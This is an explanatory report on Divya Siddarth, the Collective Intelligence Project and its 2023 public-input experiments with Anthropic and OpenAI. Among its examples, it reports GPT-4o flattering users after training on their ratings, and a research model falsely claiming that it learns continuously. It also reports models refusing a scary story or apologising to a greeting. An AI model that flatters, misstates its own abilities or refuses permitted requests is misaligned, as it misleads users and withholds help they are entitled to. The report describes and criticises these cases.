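# Divya Siddarth's interviews, talks and press coverage on democratic AI

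## Who Divya Siddarth is and where she has spoken about AI

Divya Siddarth is a political economist and technologist who runs the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that tries to give the public a say in how companies and governments build and oversee artificial intelligence. She founded it in late 2022 with Saffron Huang, a former research engineer at the AI company DeepMind. CIP's best-known work is a 2023 experiment with Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, in which about 1,000 Americans helped write the principles for a version of the model. Siddarth has argued for public influence over AI to varied audiences, including democracy scholars, AI safety researchers, OpenAI's forum, TED, and listeners of a podcast that mostly interviews opponents of AI.

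### From Microsoft to the Collective Intelligence Project

Siddarth earned a degree in computational decision analysis from Stanford in 2018, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *About CIP* page. In *The Case for Collective Intelligence @ iWORD 2022*, Siddarth (2022) recalled forming her politics at Stanford among people who expected technology to fix everything, then swinging to the opposite view. She moved to India, worked on social movements, and campaigned against centralized data stores and the spread of national technology platforms. She came to believe that technology cannot solve every problem but has to be part of the answer to technological ones. That helps to explain why her concern that too few people hold too much power so often leads her to propose technical tools, such as voting software or a new kind of model test.

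She then joined Microsoft's Office of the Chief Technology Officer as a "political economist and social technologist". In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, she discussed how to decentralize AI and what technology designers could borrow from social movements on AIhub's *Radical AI podcast*.

She gave her fullest account of founding CIP in an interview with the podcast Computer Says Maybe. She had concluded that AI would transform society and that almost nobody had any input into where it was going, which seemed to her both wrong and fixable. People asked why she would leave a good job at Microsoft for something "unbelievably niche and likely useless". The two jobs may have overlapped, since OpenAI still introduced her as a Microsoft employee in July 2023, when she was already co-director of CIP, but this is weak evidence because speaker biographies are sometimes out of date.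 She has also studied at Oxford alongside her work at CIP. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Divya Siddarth* page lists her as a master's student from 2022 to 2024 and a doctoral student since October 2024.

CIP's founding white paper described the organisation as an incubator for new ways of governing "transformative technology", meaning advances likely to alter society significantly. The paper defined "collective intelligence" broadly, as the technologies, processes and institutions that help a group form shared goals and cooperate towards them. This includes elections, markets and Wikipedia. Siddarth says she chose not to call the organisation the "democracy project" because she expects some good ways to make decisions together to look unlike democracy as people now know it.

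The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has grown well beyond its first experiments. It runs Global Dialogues, international surveys of what people want from AI and how they use it. CIP's *Democracy and AI* (2025) reports six rounds that year, with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries. It also describes Weval, a platform where doctors, academics and civil society groups can write their own tests for AI models. It lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Microsoft Research among CIP's partners and Google.org among its funders. CIP therefore works with, and gets some of its money from, the industry whose decisions it wants the public to influence. Siddarth is open about this, and told Computer Says Maybe that CIP sometimes works with companies, sometimes with governments trying to rein them in, and sometimes on building outside coalitions.

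### The AI Safety Institute, Huang's departure and the TIME profile

Before September 2024, Siddarth and Huang both spent time at the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Siddarth was its AI and Democracy lead. According to TIME, the two set up a programme that asked the public which risks the institute should test for in companies' new models. A company such as Anthropic can change its own product after consulting the public, whereas the institute could only change what it tested for in other companies' models.

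In September 2024 Huang left CIP's staff to join the Anthropic team that had worked on the 2023 experiment. Siddarth has described Anthropic as the company CIP partners with most and says that she and Huang still work together. CIP's website lists Huang as a board director. These ties are a reason to look for outside checks on what either organisation reports about their joint work, though they don't show that CIP goes easy on Anthropic.

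Siddarth and Huang share an entry in TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2024* (2024), the second edition of the magazine's annual list. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) links to it among the year's press coverage. In the accompanying profile, the journalist Billy Perrigo credits the pair with persuading Anthropic to help them run the 2023 exercise, which he says made Claude slightly less biased without reducing its performance. He also reports that Anthropic took one principle from the public's list, that answers should be considerate of and accessible to people with disabilities, and added it to the rules for the version of Claude that customers use.

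Perrigo praises the work but sees "a big gap" between "limited public consultations" of this kind and an industry that reflects what people want. By his account, Siddarth and Huang have a related worry, and want new methods of governance only if those methods do more than strengthen the companies already gathering wealth and power. Anthropic adopted one of the public's principles, which is real influence, but the company chose which one. The profile offers no way to close the gap beyond the founders' optimism about people. Siddarth told Perrigo that better governance is about "bringing out the best and canceling out the worst". TIME disclosed that its owner, Marc Benioff, runs Salesforce, which has invested in Anthropic.

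### Constitutions, alignment assemblies and Polis

Three terms come up in nearly everything Siddarth says in public.

The first is a language model's *constitution*. A language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a huge amount of writing, and further training turns it into an assistant. In one common method, which Siddarth explained on Computer Says Maybe, many people compare two answers and pick the one they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to produce answers more like the preferred ones. Nobody writes down the resulting values, which emerge from many small choices. Since people tend to like answers that are nice to them, the model can learn to flatter.

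With a constitution, the developer writes out the values as a list of principles. In Anthropic's original version of the method, the model drafts an answer, criticises it against one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the improved answers. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers by the same principles, doing much of the work that human raters would otherwise do. The name can mislead, because a model's constitution shapes the tendencies the model learns and the company that wrote it can change it at any time, whereas a national constitution binds the government and courts can enforce it.

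CIP uses the term *alignment assembly* for a process in which members of the public deliberate or vote on how AI should behave or which of its risks matter most. AI safety researchers use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to act in accordance with human values. A standard difficulty is that nobody can say what those values are. Siddarth answered at iWORD that societies have long settled such disputes through means such as elections, legal codes, contracts and even markets, and that none of these depends on finding a single set of values for all of humanity. An alignment assembly applies some of these methods to AI. The organisers recruit a group, put a question to it and pass the results to a developer or a public body.

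CIP's assemblies often take place online and are less involved than an in-person citizens' assembly, where randomly chosen people meet for days to hear experts and argue. Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, told Computer Says Maybe that in-person assemblies are very long and expensive, and that collective input has to become cheaper and faster if it is going to be more than "democracy washing". CIP's community models project works similarly on a smaller scale. Members of a group propose values and vote on them, and the values with enough support become a constitution for the group's own model. One group consisted of people coming out of long-term imprisonment.

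Polis is open-source software that can handle the voting. Participants see each other's short statements one at a time and agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements but cannot reply to anyone else's, which removes most of the opportunity for a fight. The software turns the votes into a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and groups people who voted alike. It can then identify the statements that divide the groups and the ones that all of them accept.

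A small example shows why the grouping matters. Suppose 100 people vote, and Polis sorts them into a group of 80 and a group of 20. Statement A wins 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one. Statement B wins 60% of each. On a simple count A is ahead, by 76 votes to 60. Polis's measure of consensus across groups multiplies the groups' rates of agreement (with a small correction when few people have voted):

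- Statement A: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- Statement B: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

Now B scores much higher. A large group's support is no longer enough to give a statement a high score, and a small group that rejects a statement can lower its score considerably. Whether this is fairer than majority rule is a political question, and whoever picks the measure has partly answered it. The organisers also decide whom to invite and usually write the opening statements.

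### Her main appearances

In her iWORD talk, Siddarth set out most of the themes she has returned to since. She spoke at a conference on reimagining democracy run by the security technologist Bruce Schneier. It was held at the Harvard Kennedy School, according to the Collective Intelligence Project, which posted the transcript on 25 December 2022. Siddarth wanted change at three levels: the technology itself, the governance of AI systems, and the wider institutions that decide what gets built. Her proposals included data coalitions that bargain over how companies use people's data, outside audits, caps on investors' returns, and public matching funds that come with a vote in a company's decisions. Few of these proposals are closely related to asking the public how a chatbot should behave.

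Her 2023 appearances were narrower in scope. In May she talked largely about voting systems with the technology critics who host Your Undivided Attention, in a conversation the Center for Humane Technology published as *The Tech We Need for 21st Century Democracy with Divya Siddarth* (2023). In July she and Huang joined Lama Ahmad, a policy researcher at OpenAI, to discuss public input with members of the OpenAI Forum, shortly after the company announced grants for experiments in "democratic inputs" to AI. The Anthropic experiment then gave her a result to discuss, and she built the case in her TED talk, *How AI and democracy can fix each other*, around it.

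By 2025, power was again a prominent theme in Siddarth's appearances. Her Computer Says Maybe interview seems to date from around the middle of that year, judging by the recent news it covers, such as complaints about how much OpenAI's GPT-4o model flattered its users. In August she appeared with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister and now a senior research fellow at CIP, on Possible's *Audrey Tang and Divya Siddarth on Outfitting Democracy for the AI Era* (2025). She also gave a talk, *AI + Democracy* (Siddarth, 2025), to an audience convened by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. She probably gave it at FAR.AI's alignment workshop, which CIP co-organised alongside that year's NeurIPS machine learning conference.

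| Date | Venue and format | Audience | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Radical AI, podcast interview | People interested in AI ethics | Control of AI should be decentralized, with lessons from social movements (AIhub) |
| December 2022 (transcript) | iWORD, Harvard Kennedy School, talk | Scholars, technologists and writers concerned with democracy | Siddarth called for new ways to decide collectively, and for enough organised power to put them into effect |
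| 25 May 2023 | Your Undivided Attention, podcast interview | Listeners worried about technology's effects on society | Ranked-choice voting, random selection of officials and delegated votes could improve democracy (Center for Humane Technology) |
| 13 July 2023 | OpenAI Forum, conversation with Huang and Lama Ahmad | OpenAI's invited community | Public input should shape how AI systems behave, and developers need practical ways to gather it |
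| After the 2023 Anthropic experiment | TED, talk | General public | Technological progress need not cost people their freedom; Siddarth cites the model retrained on a publicly written constitution |
| Mid-2025 | Computer Says Maybe, podcast interview with Zarinah Agnew | Listeners sceptical of AI companies | Communities should be able to steer their own models, but someone must also oversee the companies |
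| 13 August 2025 | Possible, podcast interview with Audrey Tang | Listeners interested in technology's benefits | AI can help citizens to deliberate, as in Taiwan's response to fraudulent investment schemes |
| 1 December 2025 (published) | FAR.AI, talk | AI safety researchers | Democracy must change in time to constrain AI power; Siddarth proposes personal AI agents as part of the means |

In her 2022 iWORD talk, Siddarth was already telling her audience that "these are questions of power" and calling for coalitions to stand against capital and monopoly. The table therefore doesn't show her starting with consultation and turning to power only later. She emphasized useful public input most in the middle of the sequence, when she was speaking to OpenAI's community and when the Anthropic result was new. Some of the variation is probably due to her audiences, which ranged from OpenAI's guests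 to listeners of Computer Says Maybe.

She has also made many smaller appearances. In December 2024 she spoke to Untangled, a newsletter and podcast about technology and society. The Foresight Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, lists three talks she gave for it on its *Divya Siddarth* page. One of them, the hour-long *Collective Intelligence for Collective Progress* (2023), came out on the same day as the OpenAI conversation. She has also been a guest curator for TED, a job she describes in archive.tw's *Divya Siddarth* as bringing people who work on questions such as AI and democracy to its stage. In 2025 MIT Technology Review interviewed her for an article on AI benchmarks.

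Her written interviews are mostly short and promotional. Fast Forward, which supports CIP, published *Divya Siddarth is Shaping AI With Global Input* (2025) in a series on people who use AI for good causes. All Tech Is Human's *Divya Siddarth profile interview* is more revealing. In it, she says the field must "prove repeatedly" that collective intelligence gets better results than closed development, a demanding standard that evidence could show CIP has not met.

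In 2026 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has made much of its public case in writing, including blog posts on mental health, on who should share in the wealth from AI, and on a test of how models handle free expression, which CIP built with input from 2,200 people in the US, the UK and India. The posts are credited to CIP, sometimes along with Siddarth's colleagues or guests, but none carries her byline.

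## What the experiments with Anthropic and OpenAI showed, and how they were reported

Most of the evidence in Siddarth's talks and interviews comes from two experiments that CIP ran in 2023. In the first, about 1,000 Americans ranked AI risks for OpenAI to consider. The second was the constitution exercise with Anthropic.

### The risk assembly with OpenAI

In July 2023 Siddarth and Huang discussed the ranking exercise with OpenAI's Lama Ahmad, in a conversation that the OpenAI Forum published as Huang, Siddarth and Ahmad (2023), *The Importance of Public Input in Designing AI Systems*. Siddarth said that nobody wants a public deliberation over each update to Google Sheets, and that the questions people are asked about AI should depend on why they are being consulted. She and Huang had looked at every stage of building a model, from its training data to its terms of service, before choosing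 to focus on evaluations, the tests developers use to learn what a model can do and what harm it might cause. They argued that people have to understand a technology before they can make good decisions about its values. Evaluations also don't require people to agree. If some fear manipulation and others fear bias, a developer can test for both.

Ahmad admitted having doubted at first whether this was the right place to start. Few people know how to design a test for a language model, a difficulty Siddarth herself raised, according to *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023). CIP therefore asked people what worried them, then worked out which tests might address those worries. When an OpenAI product manager asked how anyone would come to trust the results, CIP's founders promised to publish almost everything, since turning votes into recommendations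 involves interpretation that people might dispute. Ahmad said OpenAI had to act on public input slowly because a change in training could have unintended effects on many users, but conceded that the slowness might reduce the process's legitimacy.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports that 1,000 people, representative of the US by age, gender, income and region, used a site called All Our Ideas over two weeks in June. The site shows two statements at a time and asks which one the participant prefers. Each statement completed a sentence about what the participant wanted to ensure in making AI safe. CIP wrote 92 of the 136 statements, and participants added the other 44, including all of the top five.

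The winning statement was that people should fully understand what AI systems are and how they work, and that "over reliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern". It scored 67, meaning it won roughly two out of three comparisons. CIP reports overreliance as the public's top concern, but the statement joins two ideas, and some people may have voted for it because they wanted better public understanding. A call for sufficient regulation came second with 66, and a call to drop regulations and let AI "run wild" came last. When CIP sorted the statements into categories, oversight, understanding and governance ranked above every specific type of risk, the highest of which was misuse.

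CIP concluded that people "categorically reject" a Wild West approach to AI. Most participants probably do, but their choices between pairs of statements can't establish this, because they show only which statements people prefer over others. Supporters of light regulation and of heavy regulation could produce the same ranking. CIP's moderators also removed statements that they thought nobody could act on, including one that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI" at all, so participants had no chance to vote for stopping AI.

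Six participants then met OpenAI staff. One participant, who used ChatGPT daily, compared it to GPS, which has left people worse at finding their own way, and worried about losing the ability to think independently. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) recommended tests for overreliance, monitoring of models after release, and four other measures. OpenAI had promised to consider the findings and respond. In its response, it agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation but did not commit to any particular test. CIP states more confidently on its *Alignment Assemblies* page that the results "will be used to inform model evaluations and release criteria".

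### How 1,002 people produced a constitution

The experiment with Anthropic went further because it produced a trained model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment in detail. Everyone who wrote the paper worked for CIP or Anthropic at the time, so the published results come from the people who ran the experiment.

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but not race, which its tools did not track. The researchers admitted only people who had recently both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had drawn nonsense responses. The participants were therefore people already paying attention to AI. The researchers didn't expect the filter to bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023,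 but hearing of a product takes much less interest than reading about the technology and discussing it.

Participants voted on statements in Polis and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per participant, although these totals give 38. CIP's moderators then cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse, and requests that training could not satisfy, such as keeping the model up to date with current events. A typical participant can have voted on at most about one in seven of the remaining statements. The researchers do not describe a vote on the finished constitution.

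The researchers had also written 21 "seed" statements to show the first participants what a useful rule looked like, and seven of these drew on Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues thought the seeds were unlikely to have made a material difference. Yet at least nine of the 21 are recognisable in the final text, some almost word for word, and five of those nine came from the seven based on Anthropic's principles. Participants did endorse these statements, so it is fair to say they had public support. But their presence complicates the finding that the public's constitution and Anthropic's share roughly half their ideas. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the blog post that announced the results in October 2023, gives a principle about human rights as an example of the overlap, but that principle was one of the researchers' seeds.

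Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups, and the researchers ranked statements by a consensus score, which multiplies the two groups' rates of agreement. They counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution, then took public statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 ideas too. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% agreement in each (0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.72). They matched the number of ideas because the training method was known to work with a constitution of about that size, not because anyone had decided that 85% was the right level of support for a rule.

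The researchers then merged similar statements, which left 75 principles. They argued about this step. Keeping the duplicates would have given more weight to ideas that many people had suggested independently, but might have disrupted the training.

The principle on disability shows how the researchers turned the public's statements into training instructions. Three statements concerned disability. One asked for AI to be adaptable, accessible and flexible, another only for it to be accessible, and a third for it to be understanding of people with disabilities. The researchers combined them into a single sentence and then reworded that as an instruction: "Choose the response that is most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible" to disabled people. In training, the grading model uses instructions like this one to compare pairs of answers. If a blind user asks how to set up a printer,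 and one answer refers to a diagram while the other describes where to find each button, the grader should prefer the second.

A principle can shape the model only if some of the training prompts are relevant to it. The researchers used the same prompts for both constitutions, which Anthropic later called "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles may have had little to do with any of the prompts.

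*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to "a kind of rule by the majority". The consensus measure partly answers this, since neither group could impose a rule that the other rejected. It gives less protection to a minority too small to form its own group, which has to rely on other people's sympathy. Disabled people evidently had that sympathy, but people outside the West fared less well. In Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), which prints the two constitutions together, four of Anthropic's 58 principles require the model to avoid offending people from non-Western or less industrialised societies. None of the public's 75 principles does, even though the researchers had included a seed statement about respecting non-Western perspectives. The panel was entirely American, which made it a poor way to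 choose rules for a product used all over the world.

The method mostly left out matters on which participants disagreed. One seed statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither won enough support across the groups, so the constitution doesn't settle which should take priority. Many of the principles that passed are ones few people would oppose, such as being respectful or honest. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people who agree on a broad principle may disagree about how to apply it. They also acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

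### What changed in the model

The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seeds. Both were the size of Claude Instant, a smaller model in Anthropic's range, to save time and computing costs. To check that the training had worked, they also compared the pair with Claude Instant 1.2, which was already available to customers. The training took some adjustment because early versions put so much weight on avoiding harm that they answered "hey" with an apology for their previous responses.

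| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge and language (% correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (% correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| Helpfulness, from human comparisons (Elo rating) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harm, from human comparisons (Elo rating) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

The model trained on the public's constitution showed no measurable loss in knowledge, mathematics or helpfulness. It isn't clear which model did better on harm, because Huang and colleagues label the score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another. They call the 22-point gap just barely statistically significant, while Anthropic's post reports no significant difference. On the usual Elo formula, 22 points means that raters would choose one model over the other about 53% of the time, so the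 gap is small either way.

The two models differed mainly in bias. The researchers used BBQ, a test that measures how much a model relies on stereotypes when a text doesn't give enough information to answer a question. The model trained on the public's constitution scored as less biased in all nine categories, with especially large improvements for disability and physical appearance. Anthropic described this as "a clear but small difference" and the only one its evaluations had found.

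The improvement on disability fits the public's principle about it, which had no close match in Anthropic's constitution. But the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so some of the difference could be chance. The public's principles also heavily stressed impartiality, which may have made the model trained on them more willing to answer that it couldn't tell. That would lower its bias score in every category. Users would still benefit, but the lower scores would be weaker evidence that ordinary people know something about discrimination that Anthropic's staff had missed.

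A test of political opinions gives some support to this explanation. The public's model gave survey answers that were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum, apparently because it declined to give opinions more often. People who hold political opinions can still want an assistant to be neutral.

The researchers also wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution declined to take a view. The public's principles did not always help. One favours answers that show "learning from mistakes and improvement", and when a researcher asked the public's model whether it could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and claimed to learn continuously. The other model correctly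 said that it couldn't. Another principle favours the least scary response, and the public's model refused a request for a scary story.

These examples suggest that the constitution had some effect, but the researchers picked the prompts and had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle.

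### From "slightly less biased" to "pales in comparison"

In October 2023 Kevin Roose covered the experiment in a New York Times article, *What if We Could All Control A.I.?* He called the experiment a "quirky middle path" between control by companies and control by regulators. He wrote that it could inspire others if it worked, and that Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might. This is a fair account of a preliminary result and doesn't exaggerate what the model achieved, though Roose's description of citizens writing some rules leaves out the researchers' part in selecting and rewording them. The article's opening does not quote Siddarth.

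TIME's phrase "slightly less biased" closely matches Anthropic's own assessment. The magazine was less accurate about the process. It said that participants "discussed" discrimination and how toxic an AI should be allowed to be, but they voted on short statements and had no way to reply to them. Huang and colleagues list deliberation between participants as a possible improvement for future experiments.

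Siddarth gave her TED talk about a month after the results came out. *Imagining our common future: the talks of TED Democracy* lists her among the speakers at an event at the TED World Theater in New York on 14 and 15 November 2023. According to TED's description, the members of a group wrote a constitution and helped to retrain "one of the world's most powerful AI models" to follow it. This overstates the model's power, since Anthropic had deliberately used a small model and trained a research version. Saying that the group wrote the constitution is also generous, given the seed statements and the editing. TED may have chosen these words without Siddarth's input.

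Summaries of Siddarth's talk differ on how she described the result. According to one, the public's chatbot was fairer than the researchers' model, which the bias scores support. According to another, it outperformed models developed by experts. That would be wrong as a general claim, since the public's and researchers' models were equal on knowledge and mathematics.

The strongest claim for the public's model appears in a transcript published by PDIS, Audrey Tang's former office in the Taiwanese government. The speaker, who seems to be Tang, says that the constitution written by Anthropic's top researchers "pales in comparison with people's AI". The paper's results do not support this. The two models performed about equally on most tests, and the public's model did modestly better on one. Tang was not a neutral observer, having supported the project and worked with CIP on its assemblies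 in Taiwan.

The evidence does support a more modest claim that is still useful to Siddarth, which is that a company can let outsiders choose many of a model's principles without making the model noticeably less capable. Before 2023, a developer could reasonably have worried that public input would produce something incoherent or useless, and in this case it didn't. CIP goes much further on its *Alignment Assemblies* page, where it says the experiments with Anthropic and OpenAI showed that democracy "can do a good job deciding how to govern AI", although neither group of participants decided how to govern anything.

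### What remained in Claude

The public's model was an experiment. Its clearest lasting effect on Anthropic's product was an accessibility principle, which TIME reported in 2024 was among the live Claude's rules. The principle was a natural choice because it filled a gap in Anthropic's constitution and the experiment had found a large drop in bias on the same subject. It is still a small effect for a public constitution with dozens of principles, about half of them new to Anthropic.

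The public's rule had joined a list of standalone principles. In "Claude's new constitution" (January 2026), Anthropic replaced that list with a document that explains why Claude should behave in certain ways. The rule is therefore no longer a listed principle, though the idea behind it may still have influence.

Huang and colleagues published their data and the code they used to build the constitution, so other groups can repeat or criticise that part of the work. The training would be harder to repeat, since Anthropic's team doubted it could have trained the model without working very closely with the method's original developers. In 2023, at least, a group that wanted to train a model on its own constitution needed a great deal of help from the company that made the model.

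## What she means by democratic AI, and why she trusts the public

The Americans who helped write the public's constitution in 2023 could not use the resulting model, the magazine Democracy Technologies reported. Siddarth uses "democratic AI" in four senses, and whether the model qualifies depends on the sense.

### Four senses of the phrase

On Computer Says Maybe, the host Alix Dunn said "democratize AI" sounded like public relations, a way for companies to push a product to everyone and call it democracy. Siddarth didn't want to give up the word, though she noted that some people apply it to any AI made in America. She then listed four things people could have a share in.

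| Sense | What more people get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Use of AI, in a language and form they understand | A farmer asks a chatbot about crop disease in Marathi |
| Development | A part in building AI and choosing what it is for | Workers across India write and grade questions for testing models |
| Benefits | A share of the wealth AI creates | A company pays the photographers whose pictures it used to train a model |
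| Governance | Influence over the rules and over who enforces them | Patients and outside experts help set the rules of an algorithm that allocates donor kidneys |

A free chatbot that works in fifty languages is democratic in the sense of access, but not in the other three senses if one company's staff decide what it is for, its shareholders keep the profits and its managers can rewrite its rules overnight. By contrast, members of the public had no access to the 2023 model but did influence its principles, which is a limited kind of governance.

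Siddarth is interested in the "pre-distribution" of AI's benefits, which means arranging ownership and pay so that less inequality arises, instead of relying on taxes to correct it later. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has started asking the public about this. *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes its survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries about the economic future they want from AI.

She separates governance from development because she expects a small group to build most of the technologies everyone else uses. She still wants the public involved in governing them.

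### Why she prefers "collective intelligence"

Siddarth began her 2022 iWORD talk by arguing that AI developers treat intelligence as something an individual has on its own, whereas human intelligence is social and cultural. AI systems are also a collective product, since they depend on hundreds of thousands of books and Reddit posts and millions of lines of open-source code. She concluded that people should share in the benefits in proportion to that contribution.

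This is a better argument for paying people than for letting them set the rules. A dictionary also draws on the language of millions of people, and few of them expect a say in how the publisher runs it. Siddarth justifies public governance with a different argument, that AI systems affect everybody.

The name also covers more than democracy, since the founding white paper of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) includes markets. The Center for Humane Technology, in its summary of her Your Undivided Attention interview, cites root systems and bee swarms as natural examples of collective intelligence. It treats Wikipedia's collective editing as an imperfect but useful way to settle what is true. It also suggests "liquid democracy" for social media, where users could let a person or organisation they trust decide which posts to remove. Zarinah Agnew of CIP gave a more practical reason for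 the name on Computer Says Maybe, saying that people associate democracy with slowness and bureaucracy.

Collective intelligence, as CIP uses the term, is mostly about making good decisions, whereas democracy also requires that the people who must live with a decision had a fair say in it. The term is broad enough to cover systems that aren't democratic. A market, for example, can pool a great deal of information while giving rich buyers far more influence than poor ones. Similarly, if a panel of doctors wrote better rules for a medical chatbot than the public did, the doctors' rules would be preferable if we judged only the quality of the decision. Siddarth probably wouldn't judge by that alone, since she agreed at iWORD that democracy is about settling conflicts between values as well as adding up preferences.

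### Who has a say by default

Siddarth begins her case for public involvement by claiming that, on AI's default path, almost nobody has any input into where it goes. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* gives examples of the decisions at stake, such as when to release a model and which principles it should follow. Her claim is hard to dispute for decisions like these.

But users do influence models through their reactions, which developers collect and train on. Siddarth's example of how this can go wrong is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became notorious for flattery after an update in April 2025. She said a user could tell the model that voices in the walls were calling them a messiah, and it would reply that they must be brilliant.

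She criticises training AI models on people's choices between pairs of answers because it rewards flattery, and she compares it to social media algorithms that optimise for short-term engagement.

Training can also exaggerate a slight preference. Suppose a flattering answer beats an equally accurate plain one in 55 of 100 comparisons. A model trained only to win comparisons will probably flatter every time, not 55% of the time, unless some other part of its training prevents this.

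OpenAI's own explanation is similar. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer statement, which the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on a blog, OpenAI said that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the full release, the company had also tried the new model on a small number of users in A/B tests, and they seemed to like it. Siddarth treats the ratings and the A/B tests as one step, but OpenAI describes the ratings as a new training signal and the tests as a check before release. Her main point still holds, because users' quick approval was a poor guide both for training the model and for catching the problem.

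The GPT-4o example is useful to Siddarth but also awkward, because users had a great deal of collective influence over the model and that influence made it worse. Siddarth blames the shallowness of the question, though a sceptic could conclude that people can't be trusted to choose. Her explanation is plausible, because someone who enjoys a compliment may still not want an assistant that flatters them all day. But the episode doesn't show that deeper consultation would have worked. Testing that would require training one model on quick votes and another on considered judgments, then measuring flattery in both. The 2023 experiment with Anthropic tested for bias and harm but not for flattery.

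### What the public knows that developers don't

Siddarth's next premise is that the people affected by AI have values and information that its developers lack. In her 2025 talk for FAR.AI, she described three functions of democracy: reconciling values, gathering information and constraining concentrated power.

Her best example on values is political bias. There is no definition of an unbiased model that everyone accepts, so it makes sense to ask people of different politics what they consider fair. The Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives, and reports more than 70% consensus across the groups on what counts as political bias in AI. Public opinion is directly relevant here because being neutral partly means that opposing sides accept you as neutral. It can't settle everything, since people on all sides may agree on something false.

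Conflicting values are harder to handle. In the 2023 constitution exercise, according to Democracy Technologies, 56% of participants wanted AI to prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and 25% did not. A statement about correcting historical injustices had 58% support and 27% opposition. Neither statement entered the constitution because both divided the two opinion groups. Leaving them out was also a decision, and it gave the opponents what they wanted. By the standard Siddarth endorsed at iWORD, the exercise avoided one of the main jobs of democracy.

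She supports the information half of her premise with an argument associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that no central planner can gather all the knowledge scattered among people. Before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, CIP and its local partners tested models on practical questions about voting and civic life. Most gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt included the local context. India restricts prenatal ultrasound because some families abort female fetuses, and Siddarth says language models have made those restrictions easy to get around. She offered no figures, but a tester in San Francisco could easily miss the problem.

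These are good arguments for consulting people who know the local context, but weaker ones for consulting the general public, because many of the people with the relevant knowledge were specialists. For example, twenty medical professionals reviewed the questions for one Indian test on maternal health. Siddarth told Fast Forward that CIP sometimes uses civil society groups and policymakers as "proxies for the public", and that the experience of people who work on such issues every day should count as expertise. That is reasonable, but it is more an argument for counting more people as experts than for asking a random sample of Indians. Samiksha, CIP's project with the Indian data company Karya and Microsoft Research, comes closer to showing the value of consulting the public, because paid workers across the country helped build its test of more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages.

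### "People are really stupid"

Siddarth says that people tell her, in slightly nicer words, that the public is stupid and only technical experts should make decisions about AI. She replies that she would ask the public about values and leave technical specifications to others. She told Malpani Naismith, in *Democratizing AI*, that she couldn't walk up to someone on the street and ask how to evaluate Claude 3.7, but she could ask what they would want to know about a chatbot, or the company behind it, if their elderly parent spent hours talking to it.

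This works when the values can be separated from the engineering, which isn't always possible. The public's harmless-sounding principle about learning from mistakes seems to have led its model to produce a false statement about itself, and someone with technical knowledge has to notice such problems. Someone also has to decide which questions are about values, and so far CIP and its partners have mostly done that.

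The last premise is that people give thoughtful answers if they have time and a space to think. Much of the evidence is Siddarth's own testimony. She told Fast Forward that she is most doubtful just before a big consultation, and that the quality of the participation has surprised her every time. She concedes that CIP gets some hate speech and disruption. Fast Forward's *Sigmund Droid* quotes her as saying that around 70% of participants say they had never felt listened to before. This suggests that people value being asked, but it is weak evidence that their answers are good. The 2023 constitution is stronger evidence, though the people who wrote it had all recently read about AI and discussed it.

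CIP's surveys also show some signs of careful judgment by the public. In *How the World Lives with AI*, 87.4% of people feared that children would become emotionally dependent on AI, yet 80.7% saw it as a valuable educational tool. When CIP asked about using AI to help a lonely older person, only 12.6% said the risks generally outweighed the benefits, and nearly a third said it depended on the individual.

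Other answers are less comfortable for a defender of democracy. In CIP's 2025 surveys, 28% agreed that an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome, and 37% thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. Trusting the public's views on AI would include trusting those of a large minority who would give AI some of the authority that people hold in a democracy.

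### Too many evenings

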